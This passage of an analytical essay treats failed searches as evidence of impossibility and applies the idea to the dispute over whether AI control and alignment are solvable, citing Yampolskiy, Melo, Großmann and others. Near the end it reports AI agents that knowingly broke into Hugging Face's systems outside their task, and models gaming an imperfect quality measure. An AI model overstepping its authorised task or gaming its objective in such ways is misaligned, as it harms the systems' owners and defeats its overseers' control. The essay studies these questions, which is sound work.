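When a search for a remedy fails, the searchers' record on comparable problems, using the same methods, helps show whether a remedy exists. Suppose a good record raises the probability of "easy" in the worked case from 0.5 to 0.9. A failed search then raises the probability that no remedy exists from 0.2 to 0.58, instead of to 0.33. Failure is much stronger evidence that no remedy exists when the searchers usually succeed.

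In *No alternative to proliferation*, the physicist Daniele Oriti (2017) doubts that people are ever really in the position the argument describes. He draws on his experience of quantum gravity, where several approaches compete. In his view, a theory seems to have no alternatives either because scientists have set requirements so narrow that nothing else qualifies, or because they have compared a well-developed theory with rivals that few people have worked on. He recommends that scientists construct as many alternatives as they can, and develop them properly, before drawing conclusions from a lack of alternatives.

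Both of his diagnoses apply well to remedies. A long enough list of requirements will exclude every remedy, as when people insist on a treatment for mirror bacteria that would also protect every wild species. And an idea that three people have worked on for a year may look hopeless only because it is less developed than one with a large budget. So when experts report that nothing works, it is worth asking which requirements they imposed and how much work each rejected idea received.

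### How much effort a problem may need

So far difficulty has had only two values, but for many problems nobody knows even roughly how much work a solution would take. In an essay on the website of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt offers simple models for this situation. He assumes that people solve a problem once their total effort on it reaches some threshold, but that they don't know where the threshold lies.

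This suits problems that need to be solved only once and do not closely resemble others. It also explains why partial progress can mislead. If a problem breaks into ten smaller questions, one of them may contain nearly all the difficulty, so researchers who have answered the other nine may still have most of the work ahead of them.

Cotton-Barratt's test of real ignorance is that one would not put more than about 30 per cent on the threshold lying between any amount of effort and ten times that amount. A simple way to satisfy the test is to choose a lowest plausible difficulty x and a highest y, and to treat every doubling in between as equally likely to contain the threshold. Statisticians call this a log-uniform distribution. The chance that people will have solved the problem by the time they have spent effort z is

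chance of success by z = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Take difficulties from 1 to 1,000,000 researcher-years. Going from 1 to 10 has the same chance of success as going from 100,000 to 1,000,000, namely one in six, though the second step costs 100,000 times as much. If the first z researcher-years have already failed, the chance that the next one succeeds is

1 / (z × (ln y − ln z))

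The other model begins with someone who knows so little that they have no idea even of the scale of the difficulty. Once this person learns that an amount of effort z has failed, their beliefs about the total needed follow a Pareto distribution, in which large values become gradually less likely but there is no maximum. The chance that the next unit of effort succeeds is then

α / z

where α is a number that describes how quickly the large values become unlikely. A small α means that very hard problems are common. Cotton-Barratt suggests estimating it from a wide range of problems that people have solved. That would leave out the problems nobody has solved, so it would probably make problems look easier than they are. (Measured solution times can help here, and they come later.) He thinks most people would find it easier to guess a highest plausible difficulty than to guess α.

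Both models assume that the next researcher-year always has some chance of success, but researchers can sometimes see that a solution is too far off for that to be true.

### Adding the chance that a problem is impossible

Cotton-Barratt points out that the Pareto model assumes that the problem is solvable. The log-uniform formula makes the same assumption, since the chance of success reaches 1 at y. Some problems have no solution, but it is easy to extend both models to cover this. Set aside a probability q for "impossible" and spread the remaining 1 − q over the possible difficulties. After effort z has failed, the log-uniform model gives

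probability of impossible = q / (q + (1 − q) × ln(y/z) / ln(y/x))

If q is 0.1 and difficulties range from 1 to 1,000,000 researcher-years, half of the solvable cases are solved within 1,000 researcher-years. The probability of failure up to that point is 0.1 + 0.45 = 0.55, so the probability that the problem is impossible rises to 0.1/0.55, or 0.18. After 100,000 researcher-years, only a sixth of the solvable cases remain unsolved, and the probability that the problem is impossible rises to 0.1/0.25, or 0.40.

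The table compares this with a Pareto model that starts at 1 researcher-year and has α at 0.1.

| Researcher-years spent without success | Log-uniform: impossible | Log-uniform: next doubling succeeds | Pareto: impossible | Pareto: next doubling succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 4.5% | 0.10 | 6.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 8% | 0.18 | 5.5% |
| 100,000 | 0.40 | 18% | 0.26 | 5.0% |

In the log-uniform columns, failure makes the problem look more likely to be impossible, but it also makes the next doubling of total effort more likely to succeed. The upper bound causes this. Someone who is sure that no solvable problem needs more than 1,000,000 researcher-years, and has already spent 100,000 without success, believes that any solution must lie in the remaining tenfold range. One doubling covers 30 per cent of that range on a log scale. Since the chance that a solution exists is 60 per cent,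 the next doubling has an 18 per cent chance of success.

A Pareto model has no upper bound, so the rise disappears. If the problem is solvable, each doubling has the same chance of success, about 6.7 per cent when α is 0.1. The overall chance of success per doubling slowly falls as it becomes more probable that the problem is impossible.

People who argue that a solution must be close because so much work has already gone into the problem are therefore relying on a bound, and should say where they got it. If we raise the bound from 1,000,000 to 1,000,000,000 and change nothing else, 100,000 failed researcher-years raise the probability that the problem is impossible only to 0.20, and the next doubling of effort has a 6 per cent chance of finding a solution. Pessimists depend on the bound too, since their figure of 0.40 assumes a bound of 1,000,000.

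Despite the rise to 18 per cent, the chance that one more researcher-year will solve the problem is about 45 times lower at 100,000 researcher-years than at 1,000, because the doubling that starts at 100,000 takes a hundred times as much work.

### A problem with a deadline

Suppose a hundred researchers have worked for ten years on a remedy for some hazard, and the harm will occur in ten more. They have put in 1,000 researcher-years, and if the team stays the same size, they will put in another 1,000 by then, doubling the total. The log-uniform figures give an 8 per cent chance that they will find a solution before the deadline, an 18 per cent chance that no solution exists, and a 74 per cent chance that one exists but they will find it too late or never.

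There is an 82 per cent chance that the problem is solvable and a 92 per cent chance that nobody will solve it in time. Someone who says it is probably solvable and someone who says it won't be solved in time might therefore argue without noticing that they agree. The second figure matters more for planning, and most of it comes from cases in which the problem is solvable but nobody solves it in time.

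The 8 per cent is also too high, because people have to put a remedy into effect as well as find it. If manufacturing and distribution would take five of the ten years, only 500 more researcher-years are left for the search, and the chance of finding a remedy in time falls to about 5 per cent.

More effort raises the chance of success, but less than proportionally. With a thousand researchers instead of a hundred, the next ten years would add 10,000 researcher-years, and the chance of success by the deadline would rise to 28 per cent. In the model, keeping the original team and delaying the harm by ninety years would have the same effect. In practice the delay might help more, since a thousand people can't always do in ten years what a hundred could do in a century.

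The same effort is much more likely to solve a neglected problem. If a problem had received only 10 researcher-years of work so far, another 1,000 would double the total more than six times, with a 35 per cent chance of success. Mirror bacteria are probably closer to this case. A government that gives up because there is no remedy yet may be doing so when each doubling takes the least work.

### A bad approach or a hard problem

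Cotton-Barratt's models include only one kind of effort. Real researchers also have to choose which idea to pursue, and when an idea fails, they cannot be sure whether the idea was bad or the problem is hard. Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, works out how they should search given this uncertainty.

In Wu's model, a researcher can invent a new approach at any time, at a fixed cost. Each approach is either valid or flawed, and she cannot tell which. Work on a valid approach eventually succeeds, on average sooner if the problem is easy than if it is hard, but work on a flawed one never does. She wants to succeed as early as possible and can divide her effort among her approaches however she likes.

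If a researcher knows how hard the problem is, her best policy is to work on one approach for a fixed time, drop it for a new one, and never go back. If she does not know, she should return to approaches she has abandoned. Wu gives an example in which each approach has a 75 per cent chance of being valid and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. A valid approach takes half a unit of time on average if the problem is easy and one unit if it is hard. The researcher works on approach 1 until time 1.06 and on approach 2 until 2.12. She then divides her effort between them until 2.25, when she invents approach 3.

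She returns to approach 1 because of what she learned from approach 2. Wu's formulas imply that the probability that the problem is hard rises from about 60 to 69 per cent while she works on approach 2 without success. Even a valid approach often fails at first on a hard problem, so her early failure with approach 1 is now weaker evidence against it. The probability that approach 1 is valid rises from about 41 to 43 per cent, although she has not worked on it in the meantime. Her expected rate of progress on it still falls, because she now expects any valid approach to be slower. But a new approach has become less attractive too, and she would have to spend resources inventing it.

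As the failures accumulate, she gives each new approach her full attention until it has had as much work as the old ones, then works on all of them together. She waits longer each time before inventing another. Wu finds that she may also return to old approaches on a problem of known difficulty if she expects her later ideas to be worse than her earlier ones. He cites a model by Carnehl and Schneider in which a deadline can lead researchers to return to their first idea. All of these reasons for returning to old approaches may apply at once to a grave risk, so it is worth keeping a list of abandoned remedies and rereading it.

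Wu also considers the case in which "hard" means impossible. If a problem might be impossible, the researcher invents approaches only up to a maximum number and then keeps working on the ones she has, whereas she never stops inventing them if a hard problem is only slow to solve.

This version of the model also limits how much she can learn from one approach. If each approach has a 0.2 chance of being valid for a solvable problem, she would have a 0.8 chance of failing on such a problem even after working on one approach forever. The likelihood ratio in favour of "impossible" therefore can't exceed 1/0.8, or 1.25, which would raise a prior of 0.10 to only 0.12. Exhausting ten approaches could raise it to 0.51, if they were independent rather than ten versions of one idea.

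Researchers may not try that many approaches. In another part of the paper, Wu imagines an entrepreneur who bears the whole cost of inventing new approaches but receives only part of the reward for success, while her investor cannot see which approaches she is pursuing. She tries fewer approaches than would be best for them jointly, and stays too long with each. If scientists who depend on grants face similar incentives, decades of failed work on a hazard may have covered only a few ideas.

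## Impossibility proofs and the dispute over AI control

A proof can rule out even approaches that nobody has tried. For about two thousand years, geometers looked for a way to divide any angle into three equal parts with a compass and an unmarked straightedge. Their failures could not show whether the task was impossible or just too hard for them. In 1837 the French mathematician Pierre Wantzel proved that it is impossible. His proof covers every construction with those tools, however many steps it has.

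### Why nobody can trisect 60 degrees

The proof turns geometry into algebra. A construction starts with two points one unit apart. The equation of a straight line contains no powers and the equation of a circle contains no power higher than a square, so finding where lines and circles cross takes only addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square roots. However many steps a construction has, every length in it can therefore be calculated from whole numbers using those five operations, sometimes with square roots nested inside others.

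An angle of 60 degrees is the corner of an equilateral triangle. A compass and straightedge can draw one, so a geometer who starts with that angle has no extra help. Trisecting it would give an angle of 20 degrees, and with it a length equal to cos 20°. A standard identity in trigonometry is cos 3θ = 4 cos³θ − 3 cos θ. If θ is 20° and x stands for 2 cos 20°, this becomes

x³ − 3x − 1 = 0

The trisection is possible only if the five operations can produce a solution of this equation. No whole number or fraction solves it. If a fraction in lowest terms did, its numerator and denominator would both have to divide 1, so the only candidates are 1 and −1, which give −3 and 1 instead of 0. Producing a solution with the five operations would therefore require at least one square root.

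Suppose someone could build a solution that way. Let a + b√c be the one of the equation's three solutions that needs the fewest successive square roots, where √c is the last square root and a, b and c need fewer. When we put this into the equation, the terms with √c and the terms without it must each add up to zero, since otherwise we could express √c through the simpler numbers and would not need it. So a − b√c is also a solution. The three solutions add up to zero because the equation has no x² term, so the third is −2a. But a needs fewer square roots than a + b√c, which we chose as the solution that needs the fewest. This is a contradiction, so nobody can build a solution that way.

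This argument does not depend on who has tried or for how long. However many open-ended searches fail, they may still have missed a solution, whereas a valid proof shows that there is none to find. A mathematician who is sent a new compass-and-straightedge method for trisecting any angle therefore knows, without reading it, that it contains a mistake.

### What the proof leaves open

The result rules out only exact trisection with those tools, and only for some angles. A method attributed to Archimedes trisects any acute angle using a straightedge with two marks on it. Someone using the method draws a circle centered on the corner of the angle, with a radius equal to the distance between the marks, and extends one arm of the angle backwards through the corner. They then lay the straightedge through the point where the other arm meets the circle and slide it, keeping it on that point, until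 one mark is on the circle and the other is on the extended line. The angle between the straightedge and that line is exactly one third of the original.

With unmarked tools, people can still get as close as they like to a third of any angle. They can halve an angle repeatedly to get a quarter of it, a sixteenth and so on, and the sum 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + ... approaches 1/3. For a 60-degree angle, the first five terms add up to 19.98 degrees. Some angles can be trisected exactly, including a right angle, because 30 degrees is half the corner of an equilateral triangle.

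Wantzel's proof therefore doesn't stop a carpenter from making a 20-degree angle. Anyone who applies an impossibility proof to a hazard has to show that an adequate remedy would need to meet the requirements the proof places on a solution. Much of the dispute over artificial intelligence is about this step.

### Questions that no program can answer about every program

In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing proved that no method can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. This task is now called the halting problem.

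Suppose someone had written a checker that could correctly predict whether any program will stop or run forever. A programmer could then write another program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the prediction is "stops", the program loops forever, and if it is "runs forever", the program stops. The checker is wrong about this program either way, no matter how fast the computer is.

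Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends the undecidability of the halting problem to almost any question about what a program does, as opposed to how its code is written. The only condition is that some programs have the property and others lack it, which is true of doing harm. To see why no algorithm can detect harm in every program, take a program that may or may not stop, and write a new one that runs it silently and then does something harmful if it stops. The new program does harm if and only if the old one stops, so a perfect detector of harmful programs would also solve the halting problem.

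AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) uses Rice's theorem to show that no procedure can decide, for an arbitrary AI model, whether all its outputs will meet a given standard.

Rice's theorem is about checking arbitrary programs, and some particular programs can still be verified. Anyone can verify that a program which prints one word and stops will stop. A checker can also answer "I can't tell". If it approves only programs that it can prove harmless, its users will reject some harmless programs but will not run a harmful one. The theorem rules out only a checker that never makes a mistake and never abstains. It is weaker than Wantzel's result in this respect, because it does not identify a particular AI system that nobody can verify, as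 Wantzel's proof identifies a particular angle that nobody can trisect with compass and straightedge.

### Systems built to be checked

Melo and colleagues conclude that designers should build AI from parts with proven properties instead of trying to verify whatever model they have. An ordinary neural network already provably stops, because it does a fixed amount of computation for each answer. Its inputs also have a fixed length, so testing them all is possible in principle but impractical, since even 300 bits, about forty characters of text, allow more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe.

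They also describe a less demanding method, which runs a program called a judge alongside the model to check each output. If the judge rejects an output, the system instead gives a default answer that the judge is known to accept. The combined system's answers therefore always pass the check, however the model works inside.

Chess programs show how strong such a guarantee can be. The best ones play far better than any human, and nobody can predict their moves, but a few lines of code can ensure that every move is legal. The rules of chess are easy to write down, though, whereas nobody knows how to write a judge for "does no serious harm", because harm depends on what happens afterwards. Melo and colleagues assume that the judge already exists, and they say that defining it is the main difficulty in practice.

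### The missing proof of solvability

Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, uses the lack of a solution as a premise. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, asks how people can stay safely in control while benefiting from an intelligence superior to theirs. One of his arguments runs:

- Nobody has published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that this control problem is solvable.
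- Computer scientists normally show that a problem is not one of the unsolvable ones before they invest in solving it.
- So the burden of proof lies on those who claim that control is possible, and the lack of a proof shows how dangerous it would be to create superhuman AI.

*I'm an AI expert*, an opinion piece in The Hill, states that we do not know whether the AI control problem is solvable, and later that AI is very likely uncontrollable. These statements are compatible, but the lack of a proof does not justify inferring the second from the first.

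Yampolskiy could not find a single academic publication devoted to whether the control problem is solvable, and he thought that his own paper was the first. By his account, hardly anyone had looked for a proof that it is solvable, so the absence of one from the literature is very weak evidence that none exists. He also found no rigorous proof from those who believe that control is impossible, and that absence would support the opposite conclusion equally well.

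It is also unclear what a proof of solvability would look like before a solution exists, since people usually prove that a practical problem is solvable by solving it. Saying that nobody has proved AI control is possible therefore adds little to saying that nobody knows how to control AI, which is evidence of impossibility only to the extent that any failed search is.

The premise about standard practice is half true. Before looking for a fast, exact method, computer scientists often check whether their problem belongs to a class they believe has no such method, which can save them years. But they rarely prove in advance that a solution exists. For decades they looked for a method that would always determine whether a number is prime, and whose running time would grow only moderately with the number of digits, without knowing whether such a method existed. Three computer scientists in India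 found one in 2002, and the method itself proved that the problem was solvable. A proof of impossibility doesn't always end research. Programmers use tools that prove that particular programs will halt, although Turing showed that no tool can determine this for every program.

Yampolskiy quotes some of his opponents at length. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, says that the first failed attempts at a problem are weak evidence of how hard it is, unless they lead to a proof of impossibility. Yudkowsky points out that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every approach anyone will ever think of, and that a single counterexample would refute it. He adds that people use "impossible" both for what a proof excludes and for what they cannot see how to do.

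Yudkowsky said he would feel relaxed about the problem if humanity had 200 years and no penalty for failing, but he thought it more likely that the problem is solvable and nobody will solve it in time. Someone can therefore reject Yampolskiy's conclusion that the problem is unsolvable and still expect the outcome Yampolskiy fears.

### The burden of proof as a rule for action

Even if the lack of a proof that advanced AI can be controlled is weak evidence that control is impossible, it may still be wrong to build such AI without one. A burden of proof can be a rule about how to act under risk, and such a rule needs different support from a claim about what is possible.

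Yampolskiy places the burden of proof on people who claim that the control problem is solvable. It would be better placed on people who want to build a superhuman system, because building one puts others in danger whatever the company claims about control. A researcher who thinks that control may be possible endangers nobody by studying the question on paper.

Suppose that building the system brings a gain of 1 if people keep control of it and a loss of L if they don't, and that leaving it unbuilt brings neither. If p is the probability that they keep control, building is worthwhile only if

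p > L / (L + 1)

If losing control would be 99 times as bad as success would be good, p, the probability that people would keep control, has to exceed 0.99 to justify building the system. Someone who is 90 per cent sure that people would keep control should then oppose building it, and can do so without claiming that control is impossible. The people at the firing range in Hinton's example reason the same way when they treat a gun as loaded without believing that it is.

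Supporters of building advanced AI can fairly ask how much proof of safety would be enough. Yampolskiy wants complete safety, but he also argues that nobody can verify software, mathematical proofs or the behaviour of intelligent agents with complete certainty. If he is right on both counts, no developer could ever meet that standard. Requiring it would amount to a permanent ban, and its supporters should defend it as one and weigh it against the benefits people would give up.

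He replies that when extinction is possible, "there is no such thing as partial safety". Engineers can learn from a crashed aircraft and improve the next one, but nobody would be left to learn from an extinction. This is a good reason to set the threshold very high. But a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction is still not as bad as an even chance, and a rule that treats them alike gives developers no reason to reduce the risk.

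Safety engineering suggests a standard that developers could meet, at least in principle. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) contrasts ordinary AI research, which shows what a system can do, with alignment research, which has to show what nobody can make it do. On this view, a safety claim is a conjecture that has to survive severe tests, and if a system passes 99.9 per cent of a test, the 0.1 per cent it fails is more informative than the rest.

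Even this standard is demanding. To be 95 per cent confident that a system's failure rate is below one in a million, developers need about 3 million independent tests without a failure, and the tests have to resemble real use. A system that fails once in a million uses on average has about a 5 per cent chance of passing them all. Over a billion uses, that system would fail about a thousand times, which might be acceptable if each failure were a wrong answer, but not if one of them could be a catastrophe.

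The burden of proof is easiest to defend in this form, as a demand for strong evidence that grows with the possible harm.

### Yampolskiy's arguments for impossibility

Yampolskiy also argues directly that full control is impossible, without relying on the missing proof. He imagines a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger wants a restroom and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for orders and takes the passenger to the gym because it has decided that exercise would be good for them. He concludes that no arrangement guarantees both safety and control, because people can give dangerous orders while they keep control and no longer decide anything once they hand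 it over.

Yampolskiy's argument against explicit control uses the order "Disobey!" If the AI obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has also failed to do as it was told. This shows that no machine can carry out every possible order, but a sensible designer would drop that requirement. A self-driving car that rejects a contradictory order and follows ordinary ones is under control in the sense that passengers care about. Yampolskiy allows that a compromise between control and autonomy could be "very beneficial and present only a limited degree of risk".

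He also discusses babies, who get much more intelligent beings to look after them. He accepts that parents keep babies far safer than they would be alone, but points out that the babies are not in control. Many people would hate to live like that, but his trade-off would not rule it out if they were willing. The dispute is therefore partly about which outcomes would count as a solution.

Yampolskiy then collects impossibility results from more than a dozen fields and argues that controlling AI would require solving several problems that researchers have proved unsolvable. The argument is valid in form, but it needs a proof that controlling AI requires solving each of those problems. Arrow's theorem, for instance, shows that no voting system that ranks three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Countries still hold elections because they can accept a system that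 violates one of those conditions. The theorem would count against AI control only if control required a method of combining everyone's preferences that met all of them.

In another proof, he argues that no person can predict every decision of a superintelligence, because anyone who could would be equally intelligent, which contradicts the definition of a superintelligence. But controlling a system does not require predicting its every decision. For example, people who cannot predict a chess program's next move can still be certain that it will be legal.

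Yampolskiy's use of Rice's theorem is more interesting, because he concedes the usual objection in theory. The theorem covers arbitrary programs, whereas developers can design an AI to be verifiable. But he doubts that they will. A leading machine learning conference drew over 10,000 people, he says, and a safety workshop there perhaps 100. Even if each safety researcher were ten times as productive as the others, they would have only about a 9 per cent chance of building the first general AI, leaving about a 91 per cent chance that people have to deal with one that nobody designed to be safe.

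Workshop attendance is a poor measure of who will build which systems, and the argument has shifted from what is impossible to what developers will choose to do. The worry behind it is still reasonable, because developers train today's large models on examples and feedback instead of assembling them from verified parts. The models are therefore closer to the arbitrary programs in the theorem than to the systems that Melo and colleagues recommend.

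### An argument from natural selection

Some pessimists argue from evolution instead. They consider machinery that can sustain itself without people by mining materials, building factories and replacing its own parts. Its parts and code will vary over time, and variants that happen to cause more of themselves to be made will become more common. Hardware also tolerates or needs conditions that would kill people, such as extreme heat in manufacturing. They argue that selection will therefore push the environment towards what the machines need over decades or centuries. They also argue that no control system could stop this, because it can track only a small part of the machinery's effects on the world.

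Supporters of this argument compare controllable AI to a perpetual motion machine. Physicists reject perpetual motion because the conservation of energy, which has survived an enormous number of tests, applies to every machine, not because inventors failed for centuries to build one. The argument from selection needs an equally general law that selection always defeats attempts to correct it, and biologists have no such law. The speed of selection depends on how often copies vary and how many of the variants survive, and designers might be able to keep both very low.

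The argument identifies a danger that tests on a single system would miss, since a safe system could have unsafe descendants. Its supporters also reply that they don't need to prove control logically impossible, because practical impossibility is reason enough not to build the machinery. That is fair, but showing that control is impossible in practice requires evidence about rates of change and error correction, and there is very little of it for machinery that doesn't exist yet.

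### Newer impossibility results

Yampolskiy also quotes Yudkowsky on what it would take to prove that AI cannot keep stable goals. The proof would have to show, among other things, that no AI can rewrite itself repeatedly with a "bounded low cumulative failure probability". This is a good standard because the proof must rule out low risk, not only zero risk.

A small risk at every step does not always make eventual failure certain. If each rewriting carries an independent risk of 1 in 1,000, failure is certain in the long run. But if the risk starts at 1 in 1,000 and halves each time, the total never exceeds 2 in 1,000, even over infinitely many rewritings. Yampolskiy holds that every security system eventually fails. That is true only if the risk doesn't shrink too quickly, which he doesn't show.

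In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that no algorithm can determine in general, from the fact that a system is safe now, whether it will still be safe after it next rewrites itself. He also uses this argument to answer Melo and colleagues. He accepts that people can verify one fixed, finite system, but argues that an AI that rewrites itself becomes a different system. The Soviet mathematician Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that no procedure can list all the statements that hold in every finite system. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a safety certificate can last only if the system's behaviour has stopped changing.

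His argument assumes that the AI may rewrite itself in any way that a program can, and that one method must work for all such systems. Developers could drop the first assumption by letting the AI adopt a change only if it supplies a proof that the new version meets the same standard. A small program could check each proof, since checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. Gumbau Mezquita regards such restrictions as sacrifices of generality. He is right, because the AI would have to give up every improvement it could not prove safe. Computability theory can't show whether this loss would be small or so large that rivals without the restriction would get ahead.

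Other recent work makes similar assumptions. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses theorems of Gödel and Turing to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave in undecidable ways, and assumes that general intelligence requires such expressiveness. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) presents five separate barriers to finding a safe policy, checking it, learning it, storing it and keeping it through training. It includes a theorem that safe policies have measure zero among all policies, so a random choice would almost never hit one. Whole numbers also have measure zero among the real numbers, yet they are easy to name. The theorem is a serious obstacle for random search, but much less of one for a designer who knows what to aim for.

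### When checking is possible but too slow

Many of the newer results concern computing time rather than possibility. Großmann (2026) collects several of them in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, including Agarwal's result that deciding whether a neural network of the simplest kind meets an alignment standard on every input is NP-hard, so every known method can take time that grows exponentially with the network's size. Agarwal also shows that the question is undecidable for systems as general as a computer with unlimited memory, and that no finite number of observations can generally certify a system with unlimited possible inputs.

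Großmann acknowledges that these results describe the worst case. Airlines and factories can handle NP-hard scheduling problems every day because most real cases are easier than the worst ones and a nearly optimal schedule is good enough. He argues that the worst case still matters for AI because a general guarantee has to cover rare situations, and a system used millions of times will encounter some. This is a good argument against promising complete safety, but it doesn't settle whether developers can make failures rare enough or prevent the worst ones.

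Yampolskiy also argues that alignment has no well-defined target, since people disagree about values and change their minds, partly under the influence of AI itself. If he is right, that is a problem both for optimists and for those who want to prove impossibility. Wantzel could prove his theorem because the task was exactly defined. Yampolskiy lists more than thirty definitions of the control problem, and a proof that rules out one of them may not apply to the others.

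Guaranteed Safe AI is a proposal to make the task exact by combining a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that calculates how likely an AI system is to stay within the specification. Großmann objects that such a guarantee is only as good as the specification and the world model, and that the real world is too open to model accurately. The judge in Melo and colleagues' system has the same weakness. A conditional guarantee is still useful if people can check its conditions, as they sometimes can when a system does one narrow job.

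### What present systems add

Evidence from existing AI systems gives more reason to doubt that the problem will be solved in time than to doubt that it can be solved. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Großmann, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and described this as a "misalignment incident". The agents had recognised that the attack was outside their task but took part anyway. This shows that recognising what people intend is not enough to make a system comply, at least with present training methods. It doesn't show that no training method would work.

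Großmann cites experimental evidence for the same conclusion. Gao and colleagues trained models to score well on an imperfect measure of quality. Real quality improved at first, then fell as training continued. Shen and colleagues compared single AI systems with organisations of several systems, all built from models trained to follow the same written principles. The organisations met their business goals more effectively but did worse on ethics. A safety test on one system would therefore not have been enough to judge the group.

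Großmann accepts that training can strongly steer how a model behaves, that narrow, well-specified goals are achievable under restricted conditions, and that human review of flagged behaviour improves detection, though it is hard to scale. These partial successes count against the claim that nothing works. But they may be like the nine easy questions in Cotton-Barratt's example, where most of the difficulty is in the tenth.

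People who agree that nobody has solved alignment still disagree about what to do. Großmann quotes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that considers extinction from AI a real possibility, as saying that all AI development should stop until the problem is solved. He thinks the solution may never come, and that waiting for it could delay measures people need now, such as monitoring the effects of AI on society and making institutions more resilient. If AI agents began to flood public offices with submissions, for example, developers and officials could work together to limit the damage. That approach works only for harms people can notice and recover from, whereas safeguards against the extinction the institute fears would have to succeed beforehand.

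## How long open problems stay open

Anyone who proposes to wait for a solution to AI alignment, or to any other open problem, needs some idea of how long the wait may be. The best records come from mathematics, where problems have exact statements and historians can usually find out when each one was posed and settled.

### What the counts show

A conjecture is a statement proposed as true but not yet proved. In 2014 AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, gathered conjectures from Wikipedia and recorded when they were posed and settled. It updated the list in 2020. Bergal reports in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* that the waiting times closely fit an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years. On that curve, half of all conjectures are still open after 117 years and a quarter after 234.

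Many conjectures on such a list are still open, so nobody knows how long they will take to resolve. Leaving them out would make problems look easier than they are, because the problems that take longest to resolve are the most likely to still be open. AI Impacts therefore used the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. It counts each open conjecture as unresolved up to its current age, then drops it from the calculation.

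Suppose a list has five conjectures. Mathematicians settled three of them, after 10, 40 and 100 years. The other two are still open after 20 and 60 years.

- At 10 years, all five had lasted that long and one closed, so 4/5 remain.
- At 40 years, only three had lasted that long and one of those closed, so 2/3 of the 4/5 remain, or 53 per cent.
- At 100 years, only one had lasted that long and it closed, so none remain.

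Without the open conjectures, only a third would appear to last more than 40 years. The final drop to zero happens whenever the conjecture with the longest wait on the list has been solved. It also happened in the AI Impacts data, at 750 years, and AI Impacts excluded that point when fitting the curve.

An exponential curve means that mathematicians have the same chance of settling a conjecture each year, however old it is. With a half-life of 117 years, that chance is about 0.6 per cent a year, or 6 per cent a decade.

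Bergal warns that the list contains only conjectures people remember, which may distort the estimate. People may better remember old conjectures that were solved, which would make the waits look too short, and hard conjectures, which would make them look too long. Recently solved conjectures are probably over-represented too, and the later part of the curve rests on few data points. Nobody knows how far these errors cancel out.

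### Why the past rate is hard to measure

Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, also started from Wikipedia and found usable dates for 144 conjectures, 60 closed and 84 open. Their best simple model gives each conjecture a 1 per cent chance of closing each year, which implies a half-life of about 69 years. AI Impacts got a half-life of 117 years from the same encyclopedia.

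They put little trust in their own figure. The number of new conjectures grew by about 2 per cent a year, roughly in line with the world's population, so most conjectures on the list are young. For every hundred new conjectures in a given year, there were only about 37 fifty years earlier and 14 a century earlier. Such a list will contain few long waits whatever the true pattern is, and the growth can make the waits look exponential when they are not.

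The list also has too few conjectures that took only a few years or decades to solve, probably because people forget them. Hisano and Sornette tried four different families of curve and could not show that any fitted better than the others. About half a dozen solved conjectures did not fit their best model at all.

These rates can still give a rough value for α in Cotton-Barratt's Pareto model, where the next unit of effort succeeds with probability α/z. If total effort on an old problem grows by 2 per cent a year, along with the number of mathematicians, the next year adds 0.02z and the chance of success is

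0.02z × α/z = 0.02α

The problem's age cancels out, so the chance of solving it is the same every year, as in the exponential curve. A rate of 1 per cent a year gives an α of 0.5, and 0.6 per cent gives 0.3. Each doubling of effort would then solve between 19 and 29 per cent of the remaining solvable problems. But the number of conjectures competing for attention has grown too, so effort on any one of them may have grown much more slowly, in which case these values are wrong.

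### The forecast for P versus NP

P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. In December 2010, *New Scientist* estimated a roughly 50 per cent chance that somebody would settle it by 2024, based on how long 18 solved conjectures had stayed open. Readers objected that the sample left out unsolved problems, and that mathematicians had become more numerous and better equipped since many of the 18 were open.

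Despite their doubts, Hisano and Sornette put the chance of a solution by 2024 at 41 per cent. They say they allowed for the growing number of mathematicians, but a steady chance of 1 per cent a year also gives 41 per cent over the 53 years from 1971, when the computer scientist Stephen Cook stated the problem precisely, to 2024. By 2012 the problem had already gone unsolved for 41 of those years. At the same steady rate, the chance of a solution in the remaining 12 years was only about 11 per cent.

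Nobody had settled P vs NP by 2024, and The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) still described it as unsolved on 28 November 2026. This outcome had a probability of 0.5 under the magazine's forecast and 0.89 under the slower forecast, so it favours the slower forecast by less than 2 to 1. One problem can't show much about a forecasting method, which is a reason to test the method on many problems.

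### Forecasting from age alone

In November 2022, the forecaster Nuño Sempere set up such a test in *Math conjectures and their probabilities of survival*, publishing a dataset drawn from Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in mathematics. He applied Laplace's rule of succession, under which something that has failed to happen n times in a row has a 1/(n+2) chance of happening next time. Counting each year as one failure, a conjecture that has been open for 50 years has a 1 in 52 chance of being resolved in the next year.

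Sempere, in *An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace’s rule of succession performs*, gives the forecast for all 206 conjectures together:

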